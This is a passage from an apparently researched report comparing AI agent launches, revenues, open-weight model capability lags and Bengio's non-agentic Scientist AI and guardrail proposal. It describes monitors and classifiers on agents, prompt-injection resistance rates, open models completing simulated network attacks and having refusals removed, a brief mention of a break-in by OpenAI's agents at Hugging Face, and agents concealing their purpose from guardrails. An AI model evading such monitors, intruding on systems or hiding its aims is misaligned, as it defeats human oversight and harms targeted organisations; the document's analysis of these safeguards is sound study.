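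One company's launch date may also have depended on another's. Before Operator appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already named 2025 as the year agents "will work", according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025). Google had shown Jules five months before its public beta. Both companies would probably have launched agents without pressure from Anthropic. Still, Willison thought Operator's interface looked very similar to Anthropic's October demonstration. If that demonstration helped OpenAI design Operator or led it to launch sooner, customers would have waited more than 93 days had Anthropic not given the demonstration.

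### Why the companies moved together

All three companies could see that software is well suited to RL because it comes with tests. An agent can edit a program, run its tests, read the error messages and try again until the tests pass, without a person grading each attempt. OpenAI trained the model behind Codex in roughly this way. It used RL to train a version of o3, its reasoning model at the time, on real coding tasks in many software environments, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). Operator's model combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with RL and learned to use the buttons, menus and text fields on a screen.

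When Anthropic announced computer use, it also reported that its upgraded model solved 49.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. This was up from 33.4% for the previous version and higher than the score of OpenAI's o1-preview. Rivals could learn from these published scores that coding agents were becoming practical, even without knowing Anthropic's methods.

Customers gave the companies a commercial reason to hurry. Sacra estimates that Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, went from $100 million in annual recurring revenue at the end of 2024 to $500 million in May 2025. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, it said it had put somewhat less effort into math and computing competition problems and more into the tasks businesses used its models for.

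The companies also wanted agents for their own work. OpenAI's engineers used Codex for repetitive jobs such as renaming and writing tests, and Anthropic called Claude Code "indispensable" to its team. Anthropic also hoped to use what it learned from outside programmers to improve later models. A developer that stopped selling agents would lose this feedback along with the revenue.

Buyers tried competing products before a leading supplier had emerged. DoorDash was trying Anthropic's computer use in October 2024 and working with OpenAI on Operator three months later. If one supplier had left the market, a customer like DoorDash would have relied more on the other.

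### What customers paid

The clearest figures for agent revenue come from companies that sold little else. Amazon (2025), whose cloud business hosts Manus, announced that Manus had reached a revenue run rate of $90 million four months after it began selling subscriptions. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so it is weak evidence of whether customers will stay. Sacra estimated the same amount for August 2025, but both figures may well come from Manus itself.

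Sacra also put Cognition, a coding-agent company, at $73 million in June and Genspark at $36 million in May, up from $10 million in mid-April. These are an investor-research firm's estimates, not audited accounts. Adding them to the model developers' revenue would count some money twice, because part of what customers paid a company like Manus went to its model suppliers.

By late 2026 the totals were far larger but less specific. Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* puts the company's revenue from July to September 2026 at 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, when it launched computer use.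 PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gives $16.8 billion for the 2026 quarter, which implies roughly $195 million for the earlier one.

Press figures for OpenAI's run rate differ. Axios reported nearly $70 billion in September 2026, but PYMNTS put it near $50 billion in October. Both companies' totals include chat subscriptions and other uses of their models, so they are only an upper limit on revenue from agents.

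Holding back from agents has become more expensive. A developer that stayed out of agents in early 2025 would have given up a new and uncertain market. Anthropic now has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects about half of that to fall due by the end of 2030. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in its latest quarter. With a margin that thin, giving up a major product without any assurance that rivals would do the same could put those payments at risk.

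### The safeguards that came with the launches

Each company limited what its agents could do at launch. Mariner could type, scroll or click only in the browser tab the user had open, and it asked for confirmation before a purchase. Operator asked the user to take over when a site required a password or payment details. It declined bank transactions and required close supervision on email and financial sites. A separate model monitored it for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, to detect computer use and check whether it was causing harm.

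Codex launched with a stricter limit. Each agent worked in its own cloud container with no internet access, according to a safety document published the same day (OpenAI, 2025). Eighteen days later, on 3 June, OpenAI gave users the option of connecting Codex to the internet while it worked.

OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT agent carried a higher overall risk than Operator because it had more tools and would reach more people. The company also decided to treat it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra protection against severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product in that category and took the label to mean that the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats.

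OpenAI made a weaker claim in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), writing that it had no definitive evidence of such help and was acting as a precaution, because a series of small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on a separate set of hard virology questions. Seven outside experts rated it highly on knowledge questions but found it weaker on tasks that required action. Because the samples were so small, it was easier to justify caution than a firm conclusion either way.

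With the decision, OpenAI introduced a two-stage monitor that ran on all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier identified biology-related content, and a reasoning model then checked whether the response was safe to show the user. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. About a third of what the reasoning model flagged in that set was harmless. OpenAI also scanned conversations for attempts to create a biological threat and banned the users responsible.

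Some other protections were weaker than before. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator. It resisted web pages designed to trick it into fetching and leaking private data 67% of the time, compared with 75%. OpenAI had further defences around the model, including monitors and a confirmation step, so these scores don't show how often the finished product failed.

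OpenAI responded to a possible new danger by adding safeguards and launching the product anyway. If it had withheld the product, its monitoring and account bans would no longer have applied to any determined users who moved to another service.

### Coming late to the market

Google took five months to turn Jules from a prototype into a public beta, and it entered the coding market 85 days after Anthropic. It compensated by offering the beta free in every country where Gemini was available. The delay did not shut Google out, and at the end of 2025 Gemini was still one of the three model families that nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index depended on.

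In May 2025 OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf, an AI programming tool, for about $3 billion, according to a New York Times report cited in Chicago Star Media's *OpenAI launches Codex*. The purchase would have been OpenAI's largest acquisition and could have brought in thousands of customers, but Cognition acquired Windsurf instead, according to Sacra. A company that enters late may be able to buy some of the customers it missed, but it has to compete for them and may lose.

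The shift in revenue between OpenAI and Anthropic is the most suggestive evidence that a developer with a weak position in agents loses customers. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was close to OpenAI's run rate or above it, depending on which estimate for OpenAI is right. Claude Code's head start can hardly explain a change on this scale, because OpenAI had its own terminal agent only 51 days later. Better models, prices or relations with business customers could each have mattered more.

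There is much less evidence on staff and influence. Nothing in the launch announcements or revenue figures links anyone's departure to a late product. If OpenAI did borrow from Anthropic's design for computer use, then an early supplier can shape what its rivals build, and it might also shape their safeguards. Mariner and Operator launched only weeks apart and both asked users to confirm purchases, though two teams could easily arrive at such an obvious precaution separately.

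### Agents inside the developers, and the missing comparison

By late 2026 newer products had replaced the first ones. Operator's separate website lasted just over six months before ChatGPT agent replaced it, and OpenAI now marks its announcement of ChatGPT agent as outdated. Suppliers are building closer ties with large customers. Anthropic is spending $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027, and groups from Accenture, Deloitte and Morgan Stanley have already started. Customers whose staff have trained on one company's tools may be slower to switch than the early adopters of 2025.

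Some of the heaviest use of coding agents is at the companies that develop them. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, Business Standard reports. Since April, the company's monthly internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its spending on staff, excluding share-based pay. The daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. These figures don't measure how much useful research resulted, since more code is not necessarily better code and customer prices are not Anthropic's costs. But the company told investors that each version of Claude helps build the next, which it described as a feedback loop, and acknowledged that this loop could pose a considerable safety risk.

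Because of that loop, quick substitution in the market doesn't settle the larger argument about restraint. The 2025 launches support the claim that a departing supplier's customers would soon have found another supplier. They are much weaker evidence of how capable agents would be today if one of the leaders had stayed out.

If Anthropic had never released computer use, the best remaining system in October 2024 would have scored about half as high on OSWorld. The loss might have been brief, since three months later OpenAI claimed record scores for Operator's model on two other tests, WebArena and WebVoyager. But OpenAI finished Operator after Anthropic had shown that the idea worked and that companies wanted to try it. Without Anthropic's release, OpenAI might have launched later, or it might have had more customers and money and moved faster. The actual launch dates are consistent with both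 possibilities, because Anthropic was competing throughout.

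## Open-weight models that run agents

A customer who lost one commercial supplier of agents in 2025 could usually have found another within weeks or months. Open-weight models differ from commercial substitutes because nobody can withdraw copies people already have. Whether those copies can replace a leading developer's agents depends on how far they trail the best models, what they cost to run and how reliably they finish long jobs.

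### From one chip to a rack of servers

In the summer of 2025, four developers released open-weight models built for agent work: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a paper by Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a Beijing company now known as Z.ai, describes how the model was pretrained on 23 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and then refined with RL and other methods. The model solved 64.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults on which Anthropic's best model had scored 49.0% nine months earlier. The comparison is rough because the two companies may have used different scaffolds.

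GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces computation but not memory use, because the machine still has to hold all the parameters.

OpenAI, one of the leading sellers of coding agents, gave away two models that run on much cheaper hardware. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 GB of memory and gpt-oss-20b on a consumer device with 16 GB. The smaller model is a modest coding agent that fits on a good laptop. Both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and sell them. OpenAI trained them with RL and methods informed by its advanced models, including o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b almost matches gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, with 60.7% against 62.4%, but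 falls further behind on a test with simulated airline customers, with 38.0% against 49.2%.

The leading open models of 2026 are much larger, and their developers have trained them for longer tasks. Zhipu trained GLM-4.5's agents on the outcomes of their attempts and on the model's own earlier outputs. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a newer form of RL in which the model learns continuously from long tasks to improve its planning and self-correction. Z.ai also adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend, so its users do not depend on American hardware.

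DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2 in June. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and can take in up to a million tokens at once, according to the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

Anyone may download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but most organisations would have to rent servers to run them. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 needs about 753 GB of memory, or ten of the chips that can each hold gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K3 would need 35 of those chips at the same precision. Both figures leave out the memory needed for the task.

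GLM-5.3, announced in August, shows that a developer can improve an agent considerably without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. Z.ai measured a 50% improvement on its own coding test. Other developers with enough computing power could try something similar on GLM-5.2's weights, but they would need good training tasks of their own.

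### Free scaffolds

A downloaded model still needs a scaffold to run as an agent, but open-source scaffolds such as Codex are easy to get. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on agent tasks, it used the ready-made agent in Inspect, a software package for evaluating models.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 by publishing tools for running agents at scale along with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. It also published the sandbox platform, a set of isolated virtual machines in which it had trained the model to act. According to independent notes on the technical report, *Kimi K3*, this software has a permissive licence, while the weights have a stricter one. A user who downloads everything therefore gets an agent and some of the software for training a better one.

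### Measuring the lag in months

Analysts usually measure an open model's capability lag by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used one widely cited index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the index against 51 for GLM-5.2, a gap that the lag does not measure.

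The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average. Its later estimate, for the period from January 2026, was four months and eight points on the index. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Because the frontier advances in jumps, the same gap in points can correspond to different lengths of time.

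The change from three months to four is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had scored 153.5 five months earlier. At the bottom of its range, Kimi K2.6 would be no better than GPT-5 from August 2025, and at the top it would match the best closed models of April 2026.

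CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. CAISI's estimate warrants some caution because it is an American agency comparing American models with Chinese ones. But it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that no developer could have trained on.

### Why an average can hide a gap on long tasks

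CAISI borrows its method from exam scoring. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Each model gets a single ability score, so one that is excellent at short questions but weak at long jobs scores somewhere in between. The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

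| Benchmark | What the model does | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solves competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in public software | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solves hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrites a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 |

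GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are almost level on mathematics and science, where neither has much room to improve. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 scored higher on PortBench, at 60.7%. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) likewise described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on agent work. A company that relied on such comparisons could be disappointed when it moved its software projects to GLM-5.2.

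CAISI keeps PortBench private, so part of the gap may come from developers training their models towards public tests. Task length probably explains some of it too. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish 5% of the time. On a benchmark of single steps, the two agents would score only two percentage points apart. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, which reduces the effect.

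### Four to seven months on cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested short and long tasks separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts allowed at each, GLM-5.2 matched the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

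AISI then gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the leading models at hacking when it came out.

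Both sets of results suggest a larger lag on long tasks, but AISI regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also could not tell whether the models stalled for lack of hacking skill or planning. It warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking, so these figures do not establish how well an open model would handle accounts or customer service.

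In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models by six to ten months. The apparent narrowing of this gap may not last, because AISI's comparison models all date from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

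Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even that one success is weak evidence of how the model would do against a well-protected company.

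An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts is too unreliable for a business that wants to close its monthly accounts, but it can still be useful to an attacker, who can discard the failures. Open models may therefore undo a developer's restraint sooner for misuse than for ordinary work, which is the opposite of what the developer would want.

### Cheap tokens and expensive mistakes

Price is the strongest reason to choose an open model. AISI calculated that an attempt at the network attack using the full allowance of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

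Cheap closed models reduce the price advantage of open-weight models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. These figures also exclude the cost of staff who check an agent's work and fix its mistakes. On a long job where failure would be expensive, a buyer might save money by paying Anthropic's price.

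A company can also pay someone else to run an open model, so it doesn't need its own servers. Epoch AI ran some of its tests this way, through the hosting companies Together and Fireworks. A host can monitor its customers and cut them off, so it has some of the controls that a closed developer has. Customers again depend on a supplier, though they can take the same model to another host.

### How much agent work has moved

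Nobody can count all the agent work that runs on open models, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not have to report it. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which give customers access to many models through one connection, can count the traffic to each model. Their counts leave out self-hosted models, subscriptions to products such as Claude Code, and large companies that buy directly from a developer or cloud provider. They probably also give too much weight to programmers who like to compare models and switch often.

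Staufer and colleagues found that products depended on GPT, Claude and Gemini at the end of 2025, which suggests that open models played a small role in finished products, at least outside China. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think this has since changed. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Their claim is about what the models can do, not how much customers use them.

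Revenue is another rough indicator. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and had doubled its revenue every year since 2022, according to CAISI. If it doubled again, its full-year 2026 revenue would be about an eightieth of what Anthropic earned from July to September. But Z.ai gives its weights away, so others can run them without paying it. Going by AISI's prices, a customer who moved a job from Claude Opus to DeepSeek V4 Pro would also spend about a seventieth as much for the same number of tokens. Open models could therefore handle a substantial share of agent work while bringing in a very small share of the revenue.

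### Anthropic's withdrawal from Chinese-owned firms

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic withdrew Claude from any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the organisation operates. Its terms already barred use from China, but Chinese companies were reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons. Such firms could build applications that end up serving foreign militaries and intelligence services, and they could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation.

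Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described Anthropic's restriction as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. ChatGPT was already unavailable there, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), so the new part was restricting customers based on who owned them. If other American developers had no such rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could presumably have used one of their models instead.

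The affected firms could also download a replacement the same day, since GLM-4.5, gpt-oss and a reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series were already available. Epoch AI later scored that Qwen3 model at 145.8 on a general index and Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, at 144.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Z.ai released GLM-4.6 after 26 days, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking after nine weeks. The firms still missed out on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September, and models with similar scores on a general index may differ more on long coding jobs.

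The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, noted that the ban could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Alibaba makes Qwen, so it could replace Claude with its own model. Anthropic did not name the affected customers or give figures for their use of Claude, so nobody outside the company can calculate the leakage rate or say how many customers switched to Chinese models, switched to other American suppliers, or returned to Claude through a less visible subsidiary.

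If the ban had seriously hampered distillation, Chinese models might have fallen further behind. Epoch AI's second estimate of the average lag was a month longer than its first, but the lag on AISI's hacking tests shrank. Both measures reflect many other changes in training and chips, so neither isolates the effect of losing Claude.

The customers Anthropic turned away could also replace its models unusually easily, because they had close ties to China, which produces most of the leading open models. A European bank or an American hospital might hesitate to adopt a Chinese model, or might want a supplier that accepts responsibility when something fails. If Anthropic stopped serving customers like these, more of them might go to OpenAI or Google, and some might stop using AI agents for that work altogether.

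### How long restraint can withhold a capability

If one developer withholds a new ability, customers wait until a closed rival or an open model offers something comparable. In 2025 closed rivals usually did so first. Open models matter most if all the leading closed developers withhold the ability, because it then stays unavailable only until an open model matches it. That would take roughly four to eight months on current estimates, and perhaps longer for tasks that require many steps without a mistake.

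Those estimates come from a period when the leaders kept releasing models for followers to study and distil. If the leaders stopped, open developers might take longer to make the next advance, and they could also decide to hold back too. But everything already published would remain available, and GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can still add to an existing base model.

AISI calls the interval preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A delay of a few months is valuable if people use it to make these repairs, but it does much less against a danger that preparation cannot reduce.

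Users who switch to open models may also create more risk than they did before. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to continue on ten tasks that required building working exploits, although it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. Anyone who runs the model privately can remove those refusals. If unmonitored open models were three times as risky as the careful developer's agents, the break-even leakage rate in the earlier invented example would fall from two thirds to one third.

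Permanence also benefits companies that build on downloaded weights, because no supplier can alter or retire them. During the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks, and can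 later revoke that access.

In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can try to shorten that delay, but Z.ai cannot take the model back from someone who wants to exploit the delay.

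## Building AI without agency: the Scientist AI proposal

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the leading open-weight developers all kept building agents, whatever limits they put on them. The fullest proposal for doing without agents comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build it. A developer that followed the plan would have to train its models differently from the start, not just withhold an agent product or tool access.

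### Theories first, then answers

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to escape human control, so removing any one of these would prevent most losses of control. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only output probabilities. They define having a goal as favouring one outcome over another, as a chess program favours winning. By this definition, a language model that has only been pretrained has no goal of its own, but it imitates people who do, and developers usually add goals through reinforcement learning.

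The design has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data and weights each one:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data | theory).

Here L is the theory's length in bits, and P(data | theory) is the probability of seeing the data if the theory is true. Ten extra bits divide a theory's weight by 1,024. Bengio and his co-authors doubt that a theory with a hidden agenda would survive, partly because the agenda would make it longer without improving its fit.

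The second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X. It aims to average over all the theories instead of picking one:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data).

Suppose two theories fit the evidence about a drug equally well. Under one, the drug is harmless, and under the other, it injures 40% of patients. Averaging the two theories gives a 20% risk of injury, whereas a system that settled on one theory might report zero.

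The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan. Users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which avoids self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an election prediction that changes the result. For scientific work, the system could suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people would decide which to run.

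Nobody can average over every possible theory, so the network has to approximate the average. When Bengio's group wrote the 2025 paper, their preferred training methods had worked only on short theories in narrow fields. They therefore planned to adapt an existing language model first, which would give weaker assurances, and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later.

### A guardrail for other companies' agents

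Bengio and his co-authors expect competitors to build agents anyway, and they write that "the only solution" to such a race is global coordination. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if people can have many of AI's benefits without agents. In the meantime, a Scientist AI could check the agents that others build.

The guardrail lists plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the agent's proposed action breaks at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. For example, an agent told not to damage a customer's records might propose deleting old backups. If one plausible reading counts backups as records, the guardrail could block the deletion even though other readings allow it.

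Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more exact rule for deciding whether to release an answer. The system withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the odds roughly double and the left side is about 0.69. The rule assumes that withholding is the safe choice. That may be false for an agent halfway through moving a database, so the system would need a safe fallback. Many steps that each pass the check could also add up to serious harm, and an agent may take hundreds of steps on a single job.

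### Which suppliers would have to install it

In a coding agent, the guardrail would sit between the model's request to run a command and the program that runs it. Whoever controls that program can install or remove the guardrail. A frontier developer could also screen tool requests before they leave its API, which would cover many other companies' products. Neither arrangement works for an open-weight model on a private machine, where the user can leave the guardrail out. A law requiring guardrails would be hard to enforce on downloaded copies for the same reason.

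A guardrail on one company's agents could prevent accidents involving those agents even if no rival had one. It would do much less against misuse until nearly every supplier of capable agents adopted it, because attackers can choose an unguarded agent. To reduce the risks from automated AI research, or to prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, developers would also have to guard the agents they run internally.

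A working guardrail could still be a better step for one developer than leaving the market. In the earlier invented example, a careful developer supplied 30 units of use at a risk of 1 each, and its rivals supplied 70 units at 1.5 each, for a total risk of 135. If a guardrail halved the risk of the careful developer's agents and 3 units moved to rivals, the total would fall to 123. It would return to 135 only if 15 units, half of the developer's use, moved to rivals.

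Some customers would probably leave. Bengio's group says the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which could greatly increase the computing needed for each step. Wrongly blocked actions, like the false alarms from ChatGPT agent's monitor, would also annoy customers.

### Limiting how much control people give up

A milder proposal would ban only the most autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by how much control a person hands over. All four authors were at Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models.

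| Type of system | What the model decides | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including the tool's inputs | What the system does |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
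| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues compared the benefits and risks of greater autonomy, using product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. For instance, a multi-step agent can build further mistakes on a wrong answer, while a simple processor only displays it. An outsider can also hijack an agent and make it leak confidential information. The researchers recognise that more autonomous agents can be more helpful, and they favour semi-autonomous systems over a ban on all agents. They didn't measure how often systems at each level of autonomy cause harm, so they give no figure for how much risk a developer would remove by stopping one level short.

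The top level is also hard to define. Codex and Claude Code both write and run code, which would put them at that level in the table. But Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent in a locked container might count as semi-autonomous. If running code in a container still counts as full autonomy, a developer would have to drop some of its most valuable products. Otherwise, it could keep them and improve the container.

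Bengio's proposal differs from building semi-autonomous products because it targets the goals that training may put into a model. A semi-autonomous product could still contain a model with unwanted goals, though the model would have fewer ways to act on them.

### Whether agents out-compete tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that the "tool AI" approach, which restricts AI to giving information and has people approve and carry out every action, would fail. Gwern predicts that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than agents, which can act for themselves and learn how to learn. Gwern reasons that every problem is ultimately a reinforcement-learning problem. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on the website for the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that training systems to be more effective tends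 to make them behave more like agents, whatever their engineers want.

Events since then have mostly supported Gwern's view of the market. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that the best model solved 2% of the problems in a test of real software engineering at the start of 2024 and 71.7% by December, and attributes the gain to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Large numbers of customers then paid for coding agents. In an interview reported in Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (January 2026), Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents, under pressure to earn quick profits and cut costs.

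According to TIME, Bengio replies that people can have AI's benefits without agents. Programs that predict the structure of proteins already help biologists without acting as agents. Agents also get much of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict data. These are good reasons to think a non-agentic system could be useful, especially in science, but they don't show that a company could sell one to a customer who wants finished software.

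A guardrail avoids much of this competition because customers would use it alongside an agent. But if Gwern is right that agents will be more intelligent, a non-agentic guardrail may not be able to keep up with the agents it checks. Judging a proposed action may be easier than thinking of it, but it is harder when the agent conceals its purpose. Bengio's group leaves open whether a guardrail could guarantee safety against such an agent.

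### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even a perfectly honest predictor could become part of an agent. A user could ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, have a program carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. The program would supply the memory and the goal that the predictor lacks. Codex uses much the same loop. Bengio and colleagues described this route themselves in 2025.

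*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument that doesn't depend on users wanting an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best realistic plan to reach a goal, that plan may be to let the tool act, because the tool is one of the most powerful resources the person has.

LawZero proposes putting any agency into a scaffold whose code people can read and audit, and having the predictor check each action for harm. A second copy of the predictor can screen questions and answers for misuse. An agent built this way might well be safer than one that learned its goals through RL, because its goals would be written down. But the protection depends on who holds the weights. If LawZero or anyone else published a capable predictor, users could connect it to a scaffold without the checks. Bengio and his co-authors accept that technical measures cannot solve this alone and that laws and treaties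 are also needed.

### LawZero's mathematical argument

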